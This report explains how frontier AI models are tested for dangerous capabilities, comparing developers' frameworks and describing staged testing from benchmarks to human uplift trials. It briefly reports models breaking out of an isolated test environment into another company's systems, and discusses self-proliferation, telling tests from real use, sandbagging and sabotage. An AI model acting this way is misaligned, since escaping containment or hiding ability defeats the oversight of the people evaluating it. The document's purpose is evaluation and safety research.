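# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: ordering the tests by risk, and testing in steps

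## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and why does the order of testing matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could help cause severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before releasing them. Outside evaluators, including government bodies and nonprofits, often get early access and run their own tests. The results help developers decide whether to release the model, what safeguards to put around it, and how tightly to guard the model itself.

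### The basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could help cause severe harm, whether or not it ever does so. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington policy institute CSIS, limits the term to skills that materially weaken a constraint on a credible path to harm, which excludes many impressive skills. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person hardly any closer to a bomb, because that person still has no centrifuges or fissile material. The same explanation might be more useful to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

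To judge such cases, evaluators need a *threat model*, which describes how a particular actor could use a capability, through a series of steps, to cause a particular harm. For example, a person without laboratory training might use a model's advice to grow a known pathogen and then release it. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask what AI might contribute to it, or start from a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Good threat modelling usually does both, but it still relies heavily on expert judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's promise to map the most likely and consequential threat models. It gave the method 25% for precision,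 partly because the developer had not explained how it would identify the bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop most actors.

A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

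*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. It matters because a test records only how a model performed on that occasion, which may be less than it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that refuses a question about viruses may well know the answer, so SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

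*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than with ordinary resources alone. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Reading this as 4.7 times the probability would exaggerate the difference. If one in five of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), the same odds ratio would mean that a little over half of the group with the model succeeded.

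### The 2023 proposal

The approach originated in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and research nonprofits. Researchers already tested models for bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but very few tests addressed harm on the scale described in the paper, which was tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order.

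They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Several of these would directly help a human attacker, while others would mainly help a model escape control. Situational awareness, for example, includes the ability to tell training, testing and real use apart, and self-proliferation includes breaking out of a computer system and earning money to run more copies. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several capabilities. They advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

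Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test at almost every stage. Developers would look for warning signs in weaker models before starting a large training run, test at regular intervals during the run, and test again before release. They would keep testing after release because users find new applications and developers change their models. The paper also raised the possibility of testing a model before a company's own engineers start using it, although most attention at the time went to the public launch.

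A few such tests already existed. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and OpenAI and its outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals. The paper acknowledged that testing could miss some capabilities. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step significantly improved its performance, so earlier tests would have underestimated it. The paper also warned that too much faith in test results could lead developers to release risky models.

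The proposal called for tests covering as many plausible threat models as possible, but it did not specify an order for running them. It listed the nine capabilities without ranking them and left it to later research to establish which combinations were most dangerous.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In addition to dangerous-capability evaluations, the 2023 paper proposed alignment evaluations, which test a model's propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. Measuring this propensity, or what a model *tends* to do, requires different tests from measuring what it *can* do.

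Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. A tendency behaves differently, because a model can have too much of it or too little. The authors therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

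P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

In the formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper edges of the range in which the model does well, and A scales the peak to 1. If b₂ goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary one for capability. For example, suppose the choice is between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both do worse on average than someone moderate about risk, who takes the even chance of $30.

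The experiments used models from six families, pushed towards one or the other extreme of tendencies such as risk aversion and introversion. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and capability and tendency together predicted performance better than either alone. The questions were deliberately easy, so that lack of skill would not determine the results, and the tendencies were mild. This is decent evidence that capability and tendency can be distinguished, but rather weak evidence about weapons or hacking.

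A model can have a dangerous capability without a harmful tendency, or the tendency without the capability. As CSIS points out, an obedient model may help a malicious user, while a model that breaks rules may lack the skill to do much damage. A tendency can also hide a capability. A model that communicates well but has little inclination to manipulate may do badly in a persuasion test, yet someone who later prompts or retrains it differently may get it to perform far better. Testers use elicitation largely to get past such tendencies. From here on, this report is about capability, meaning what a model can do when somebody, or the model itself, makes a serious attempt.

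### Four kinds of evidence

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The cheapest method is a question set. Evaluators ask the model many questions from a field such as virology, and a second model grades the answers against criteria written by experts. These tests cover a wide range of material quickly, but they do not resemble the way people use a model. Failing to draw out the model's full ability can distort the score, as can grading errors. AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

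Long agent tasks come closer to real work. Evaluators give the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In a capture-the-flag exercise, common in cybersecurity, the model has to find a marker hidden in a target computer system, and software can check whether it succeeded.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help. They may follow the defined steps of a scenario, or start with a broad goal and see how much progress the model can make towards it. This gives much richer insight but covers fewer cases. AISI, for example, usually tests each scenario only once.

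Human trials measure uplift directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They take a long time and need careful design, so running one for every capability of concern is impractical. They can also distort the result because, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes, a rigorous trial provides things a real attacker would have to obtain, such as a laboratory and materials. Organisers cannot let participants make a weapon, so they set harmless substitute tasks, and somebody has to show that these are good substitutes.

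Stronger evidence generally takes longer to gather. AISI estimates that automated tests take a few days, while a deep examination with full expert red-teaming and perhaps a human trial can take several weeks. Evaluators therefore tend to begin with quick screens and keep the slow methods for models that give cause for concern. A human trial can also show what level of ability is worrying, and evaluators can then watch for that level with automated tests.

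### Why the order matters

The order of testing matters because evaluators have only days, too little time to run every test on every model. Outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, the head of policy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told the American broadcaster NPR. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days for OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 and received four. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

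People who can do this work are also scarce. The same report includes an estimate that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some of the time pressure comes from the companies, which can largely dictate terms to evaluators. A legal minimum testing period would ease that pressure, but it would not make human trials cheap enough to run on everything. AISI copes with the short time by designing its tests before the model arrives, so that it can run them at once. It therefore decides much of what to examine before it has seen the model.

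Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Missing a dangerous capability can lead to harms that are severe and may be irreversible, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that these typically give too little warning for a developer to react. A false alarm usually leads to some weeks of further testing, or to safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the capability, M the harm from missing it and F the harm from a false alarm. Acting as if the model has the capability does less expected harm whenever *p* exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, that means any probability above 1 in 100. Nobody has a reliable figure for M, and the harm from false alarms adds up, particularly in biology, where the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop drugs.

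The asymmetry between false alarms and missed dangers matters most in the first test. A closer examination can correct a false alarm from a quick screen, but a model that the screen wrongly clears may never be examined more closely. Early tests therefore have to err on the side of raising alarms.

Finally, some risks begin long before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), misuse by the developer's own staff, and models that pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Once the weights exist, a thief can take them, even if the company withdraws the model from the public and stops training or using it. Accidents can also happen during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their isolated environment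 and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Some dangers therefore have to be tested for earlier than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only when a model is widely available, so developers can test for it close to release. Tests for autonomous action, deception and capabilities that a sophisticated adversary would want to steal may have to come earlier. An evaluator who ranked dangers only by how much harm they could cause could easily test for some of them too late.

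AISI still considers it an open scientific question how far light tests can substitute for heavier ones, and where they would miss something. The two questions to settle are which danger evaluators should look for first and whether small, partial tests can stand in for tests of the whole capability.

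## Which dangers do evaluators test first, and on what grounds?

Developers have no agreed formula for ranking dangerous capabilities, but most appeal to some mix of six considerations: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, whether anyone could undo it, how soon models may have the capability, whether harm could happen before release, and whether testers can measure the capability. These considerations often conflict. Nuclear weapons, for example, would rank near the top of most lists for severity, but a private company can hardly test for them.

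### The grounds for ranking

Evaluators usually consider severity first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company tests for, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category but gives priority to biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage. It treats the results of those tests as its indicator for the whole category. This approach could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry.

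Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers* that to judge how likely a harm is, evaluators need to know what malicious users can already do and what conditions they would face, as well as what the model can do. For example, many criminals already extort money from hospitals by hacking them, while very few have tried to start an epidemic.

Testing for a danger is more urgent if the harm can't be reversed. A company can often patch a software flaw soon after an attack, but nobody can recall a biological virus once it is spreading. How soon a danger might arise also matters, because developers need time to build tests and safeguards. A danger that models might pose next year may therefore deserve attention before a worse one that seems a decade away.

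Before release, the main dangers are what a model could do inside the company and what a thief could do with it. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model at its High threshold, and during development as well for one at its Critical threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that could help outsiders build weapons or hack needs safeguards on its use only for external release, while one that could greatly speed up AI research also needs them for high-risk uses inside the company. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has made the risk of harm before release harder to ignore. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

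Measurability is the odd one out, because it depends on the testers' tools and has no bearing on how bad the danger is.

### What the main frameworks cover

OpenAI has the most explicit criteria. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely tracks the potential for that harm.
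- The harm would be severe, in the sense given above.
- The outcome is new, meaning that people could not achieve it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Three categories currently meet all five conditions: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these for every release that the framework covers. It is still developing threat models and tests for its research categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five conditions.

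These conditions determine which capabilities go on the list, but not their order. A capability that fails one condition is dropped, however strongly it meets the others. The causal path to harm only has to be plausible, so evaluators don't have to estimate whether its probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The conditions also leave out how soon the capability might arrive.

The published criteria date from April 2025, and OpenAI may soon change them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still using the old labels in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

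Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then asks what minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. It calls this capability threshold a critical capability level. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, but its framework gives no order of testing.

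Google's document comes closest to ranking dangers where it recommends how strongly to protect a model's weights, on a scale adapted from the research institute RAND. It recommends level 2+ for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, rising to level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. But these levels also reflect who might try to steal the model. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from help with weapons have low to medium resources and probably could not carry out a sophisticated theft, so the lower level does not mean that Google thinks weapons would do less damage.

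Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026, sets thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, serious sabotage by the model itself, and the automation of research. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) covers the Code's four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on European and Californian legal requirements.

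| Framework | Dangers covered | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracked: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement. Research: nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Outside the framework |
| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; stealth and situational awareness | Included, but "exploratory" |
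| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research, sabotage | No threshold |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control | Included |

All four cover biological weapons and some form of danger from the AI system itself. They disagree most clearly about persuasion.

The US government has started with hacking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed its testing framework in August 2026, weeks after AI agents broke into real companies. President Trump ordered the framework in June, so the July break-in at Hugging Face cannot be the original reason for the choice. There are still several grounds for testing hacking first. Attacks are common, models can already carry them out, and software can often check whether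 an attack has worked.

### Ranking three dangers by expected harm

A standard way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Suppose an evaluator considers three dangers that could occur in the coming year and puts a money value on all the damage, including deaths. The figures in this table are invented.

| Danger | Damage if it happens | Likelihood | Expected harm | If ten times less likely | If ten times more likely |
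|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from an engineered virus | $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | $200 billion | 1 in 50 | $4 billion | $0.4 billion | $40 billion |
| Mass fraud using persuasive models | $40 billion | 1 in 20 | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | $20 billion |

On the central estimates, the epidemic ranks first and the fraud last, but a tenfold error in either likelihood could change the order. If the true chance of an epidemic is 1 in 10,000, its expected harm falls to $1 billion and it ranks last. If the evaluator has instead underestimated the likelihood of the fraud by a factor of ten, the fraud ranks first.

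An error much smaller than a factor of ten could change this order. The epidemic no longer ranks first if its likelihood is below 1 in 2,500. When two likelihoods could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the evaluator can be sure which danger is worse only if their expected harms differ by more than a factor of 100, and the largest difference in the table is a factor of five.

Uncertainty about how likely a catastrophic danger is, if anything, gives evaluators a reason to look at it early, especially if a test could narrow the range. If an evaluator considers 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 equally credible for the epidemic, the average is about 1 in 270, mostly because of the highest figure. The expected harm is then $37 billion, nearly four times the estimate from the middle figure alone.

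A severity floor like OpenAI's gives a different result. The fraud does $40 billion of damage, which is below the floor of hundreds of billions, so it is left out of the ranking even if it is ten times more likely than expected and would come first on expected harm.

Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where the evidence can support them, as in nuclear safety and aviation. They think cybersecurity is a promising case, because organisations already report many attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. For some other dangers, the error bars would be unacceptably wide. For instance, the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. In such cases they suggest choosing a set of representative scenarios and grading the danger by how much of each scenario has come about. This avoids false precision,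 but the grade still depends on which scenarios people choose.

### How little ranking developers publish

Few developers publish anything like this calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies' frameworks by the nonprofit SaferAI, found no published probability or severity scores for threat models. Nine of the twelve monitored two to four broad areas of risk, and most did not explain why they prioritized those areas or left others out. OpenAI and Meta had published criteria for inclusion but had not said which criteria each excluded danger failed to meet.

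The reviewers also scored how well each company prioritized the most severe and probable risks, with results from 0 to 75%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored highest because it rates the likelihood and severity of different harms on a scale from low to very high, although it does not rate specific threat models. Cohere also had the lowest overall score of the twelve, 8%, so a company can have a clear ranking method and still have a weak framework. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently does not apply the formula to particular scenarios. Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios, including xAI's five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but neither company scores them. A developer that combined these existing practices would have most of what it needs for a systematic ranking.

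All twelve companies also scored between 0 and 10% on having a process for finding new kinds of danger. This is a problem because even a careful ranking leaves out dangers that nobody has identified.

SaferAI's review covered only published frameworks, so it could not detect ranking that companies do in private. It checked whether each framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions it assessed, though Google's new one still contains no scores of this kind. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies.

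Developers rank dangers by judgement, and they have some reasonable grounds for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which companies choose broad areas of risk through threat modelling, usually with outside experts, and then build detailed scenarios from historical data and expert predictions of what models will be able to do. The choice of tests also depends on the company's resources, how capable the model is likely to be and how the company plans to release it. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science is young. Readers could easily take a published probability as a sign of knowledge that nobody has. OpenAI says that it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. Publishing a detailed ranking of routes to a weapon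 could also help an attacker choose one.

These seem to be good reasons not to publish exact figures on weapons, but weaker reasons to leave exclusions unexplained. Rough ratings like Cohere's aren't presented as precise and reveal little, and they would at least let outsiders see where they disagree.

### The pull towards what is easy to measure

Some developers say they take measurability into account. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, says it ranked capabilities partly by how feasible they are to measure. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy, and self-replication because, it says, research on their likelihood is immature and often lacks clear threat models or developed methods.

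A threshold is of no use if no test can show that a model has reached it, and testers who have only a few days with a model should probably not spend them on tests whose results nobody can interpret.

Leaving a danger unmeasured does not make it smaller, so a danger that is severe but hard to test is difficult to rank. Nuclear weapons are a clear example. A nuclear weapon could easily cause harm that OpenAI would count as severe, yet in 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to its research categories. It gave two main reasons. The first is that building a weapon involves large physical barriers, such as getting fissile material, which make it less likely that a model's help would make the difference. The second is that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The physical barriers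 are a good reason to rank the danger lower, but the secrecy is only a reason to have somebody else do the testing. OpenAI does say it will consult US national security officials.

The pull toward measurable dangers can also reinforce itself. If developers test mainly what they can already measure, they gather data and improve their methods in those areas, while methods in other areas stay immature and those areas keep failing the measurability condition. Research categories are a sensible partial remedy, since they commit a company to developing the missing tests. But OpenAI promises to measure only its tracked categories at every covered release, and it sets no deadline for moving research categories to tracked status. Developers would do better to rank dangers without regard to measurability, then use measurability to decide how to respond to each one. A severe danger with no good test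 would then stay on the list and call for research, outside help or precautionary safeguards.

### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion was among the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, then removed it from its Preparedness Framework. The company said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that other measures would cover persuasion, including investigations into misuse and limits on the use of its products for political campaigning.

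In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The study measured capability, while OpenAI had mainly appealed to severity, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI made a mistake. Getting someone to make a donation does far less harm than causing thousands of deaths. In the expected-harm calculation, the result is a reason to raise the likelihood that somebody could use a model for mass fraud or propaganda. It is much weaker evidence of how much damage they would do, which depends on how many people they could reach, how long the effect lasts and whether other people are arguing back.

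The result shows that researchers can measure persuasion, and can do so fairly safely with ordinary volunteers, which isn't possible for bioweapons. They cannot yet measure well the connection between winning arguments and causing severe harm. OpenAI's measurability condition asks for tests that closely track the potential for harm, so persuasion may still fail it even though the capability itself is relatively easy to test.

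Google considered the same danger and kept it in its framework. Its threshold requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The donation result shows a change in behaviour, but the stakes for each donor were presumably low. Google also calls its threshold exploratory and recommends against very costly security measures for models that reach it, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. The two companies therefore seem to agree about much of the substance and differ mainly on whether a slow and poorly understood danger should have a formal place in the framework.

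A better objection to OpenAI's decision concerns its definition of severe harm. OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and leaves out disruption of the political order, which Shevlane and colleagues included. Under OpenAI's definition, a manipulated election might not qualify unless it led to violence or a financial crisis, even though the result could be very hard to reverse. Persuasion probably ranks low under this definition, but could rank much higher if political damage counted too. Further experiments on persuasion cannot settle which harms should count.

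Evaluators also have reason to test persuasion, even if it belongs fairly low on the list, because it contributes to other dangers. OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over access or information, and a model that is good at this would be more dangerous as a hacker. Evaluators could therefore learn something from a persuasion test about cyberattacks, which OpenAI does track. There is also a legal reason to test persuasion. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and since May 2026 OpenAI has covered it in its Frontier Governance Framework, though still not in the framework it uses for the most serious risks.

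## How does testing move from quick screens to full assessments?

Once evaluators have chosen a danger, they must decide how deeply to test each model for it. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes three stages, drawn mainly from its member companies' practice.

| Stage | What evaluators do | Testing can stop if | Testing goes on if | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
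| Comparison with earlier models | Run mostly automated benchmarks and compare the scores with those of a model already judged safe | The new model is no more capable, or slightly more capable but far from the threshold | The new model is clearly more capable, or close to the threshold | Days |
| Bottleneck assessment | Test for the abilities that experts think most attackers lack | The model clearly lacks at least one of them | The model has all of them | A few days to a couple of weeks |
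| Threat simulation | Have people with the model, or the model alone, carry out a large part of the threat model under safe conditions | The model gives little help, or adds little risk | There is no deeper test, and the result goes into decisions about safeguards | No published figure, but much longer for human trials |

Suppose a developer has released Model A without special safeguards for biology and has now trained Model B. The developer's capability threshold is the ability to substantially help someone with basic training in biology make a known pathogen. The figures for both models are invented.

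### Comparison with earlier models

Suppose a developer has already judged model A safe enough to release. If model B does consistently worse than A on biology benchmarks, the developer can argue that B is safe enough to release too. It can also argue that B is about as capable as another model it released with particular safeguards, and apply the same safeguards to B. Both arguments depend on the developer's judgement of the earlier model having been right.

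Evaluators usually run a mix of benchmarks. LAB-Bench covers practical tasks in biology research, WMDP covers knowledge that might interest people seeking weapons, and general science tests such as GPQA can pick up improvements that the specialised tests miss. The evaluators have to prompt the two models they are comparing in the same way, check that neither saw the questions in training, and find out whether a model scored low because it refused to answer. They also need tests that are still hard for both models, since they can learn almost nothing about which is better if both score 98%.

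To save time, developers may run only part of a large benchmark and go on to the rest if the score comes near a level of concern. Suppose B's developer starts with 100 of a benchmark's 400 questions, and has decided in advance to look more closely at any model that scores 65% or more. If the questions are a random sample of those it might have asked, the 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is roughly

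±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50% on 100 questions has a margin of about 10 points, so the model's true level would very probably be below the 65% threshold and testing could stop. Model B scores 63%, which means its true level could be anywhere from 54% to 72%, so the developer runs all 400 questions. B now scores 66%, give or take 5 points, while model A had scored 52%. B's true level could still be on either side of the threshold, but under the developer's rule it moves on to the next stage of testing.

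The same 14-point rise might matter less for a model far below the threshold, since even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Near the threshold, a small benchmark gain could correspond to a real increase in danger. Benchmarks are also only indirectly connected with harm, so this stage is better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones.

### Bottleneck assessment

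Suppose experts tell the developer that most people with basic training would fail either because they could not plan the laboratory work from incomplete published methods or because they could not work out why an experiment had gone wrong. The evaluators test B for each ability separately. For troubleshooting, they might show B images and descriptions of failed experiments and compare its answers with those of trained virologists.

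Testers use a version of model B that refuses as little as possible. How much further they go to draw out its capabilities depends on the attacker in the threat model. A lone novice would probably rely on common jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) and easily available tools, while a well-funded group might remove the safety training.

An attacker in this threat model has to both plan the work and troubleshoot it, so testing can stop if B clearly fails at either. Developers often use expert performance as the dividing line. If virologists average 40% on the troubleshooting questions and B had scored 15%, the developer could have argued that novices would still get stuck. But B scores 45% and also beats the experts at planning, so the developer can adopt safeguards as a precaution or go on to a threat simulation.

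Clearing a model because it lacks one ability saves a lot of work, but it depends heavily on whether the experts chose real bottlenecks. Using expert performance as the threshold also assumes that people well below that level could not do serious harm. This seems reasonable for some steps and doubtful for others, particularly if an attacker can fail many times and keep trying.

The time this takes varies because the work has several parts. Evaluators run automated tests and then more manual ones, analyse the results, and have experts review them. If the experts suspect the model could do better, the evaluators may have to improve their elicitation and test again.

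### Threat simulation

For the simulation, the developer recruits 120 people with basic training in biology. Half of them, chosen at random, work with B, and the other half have only ordinary online resources. Both groups attempt the same sequence of laboratory steps, using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Of the 60 people with B, 15 succeed (25%), compared with 6 of the other 60 (10%). The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28 points.

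Because participants attempt the whole sequence, the developer no longer has to assume that particular steps are bottlenecks. If the two groups had done about equally well, the developer could have argued that B gives little practical help despite its high scores, but only cautiously, since a trial of 120 people could easily miss a modest effect.

Researchers have not agreed on how to get from uplift to an estimate of risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to try, and their chance of success in real conditions. The simplest way to do so is to multiply:

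extra successful attacks per year = N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × s.

N is the number of people with suitable training who can use the model, a is the share of them who would attempt an attack in a given year, and p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model. s is the chance that somebody who succeeds in the trial would also succeed in real conditions. If N is a million, one of them attempts an attack each year and s is 1 in 10, B adds 0.015 successful attacks a year, or about one every 67 years. Varying only the uplift across its confidence interval gives a range from one every 36 years to one every 500.

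The trial reduces uncertainty only about the uplift. A laboratory study can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, and the estimate of that number could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, the developer knows more than it did after the benchmarks and can use the result to judge whether its planned safeguards would reduce the risk enough.

Some threat simulations involve no human participants. To test for autonomous hacking, for example, evaluators can give a model a realistic software environment and see whether it finds a new flaw and carries out a complete attack on its own. Such a test requires no recruitment or laboratory work, so developers can probably fit it into a release schedule more easily than a biology trial.

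### What triggers deeper testing

A large developer trains many models and must decide which ones to examine. The simplest criterion is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a set amount, unless they are specialised. For instance, a small model trained mainly on biological sequence data could be dangerous in biology but useless for most other purposes.

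Developers can also use compute to decide when to repeat a full assessment. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, sets the threshold at four times the effective compute of the last model that was fully assessed. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more computation. For example, a model trained with twice the computation, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute.

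A jump on general benchmarks is another trigger, and developers can watch for one during training. Before a model is ready for ordinary benchmarks, they can measure its perplexity on scientific texts, which reflects how well it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word):

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Nobody can yet reliably predict from such figures what a model will be able to do in practice, but a sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to investigate. So is a surprisingly low score, because the test may be faulty or the model may be sandbagging.

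Some changes hardly affect benchmark scores. A model that could watch a novice at a laboratory bench and correct their mistakes might add real danger, even if it scored below other models on written questions. So when a model gains a new ability, such as operating a computer or using laboratory tools, experts have to judge whether it would let an attacker do something that was previously too difficult. Often it would not, and the Frontier Model Forum gives basic computer use and longer context (taking in more text at once) as examples of commercially valuable abilities that may need no extra testing.

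Finally, developers can retest after a fixed time. This is crude, but it prompts a test even when nobody has noticed a change. METR's template requires a full assessment at least every six months, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models after the main training run. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which makes compute a less reliable warning sign than it used to be.

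### How the developers' schemes differ

OpenAI calls its quick tests scalable evaluations, and it decides in advance what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that some of these tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a high score does not prove that it has. To decide, OpenAI also considers expert red-teaming, advice from specialists and more expensive third-party tests. It treats what testers elicit on one occasion as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

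OpenAI also uses its slower tests differently from the Forum's sequence. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it runs periodic "deeper dives" to check that the scalable evaluations are still valid. A developer that closely examines only the models its quick screen flags may never find out that the screen is missing dangerous capabilities. Regular deep examinations can reveal this, provided they sometimes include models the screen has cleared.

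Astra's cybersecurity tests in 2026 followed roughly this pattern. After a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It gathered more evidence and concluded on 1 September, more than three weeks later, that Astra did meet the threshold.

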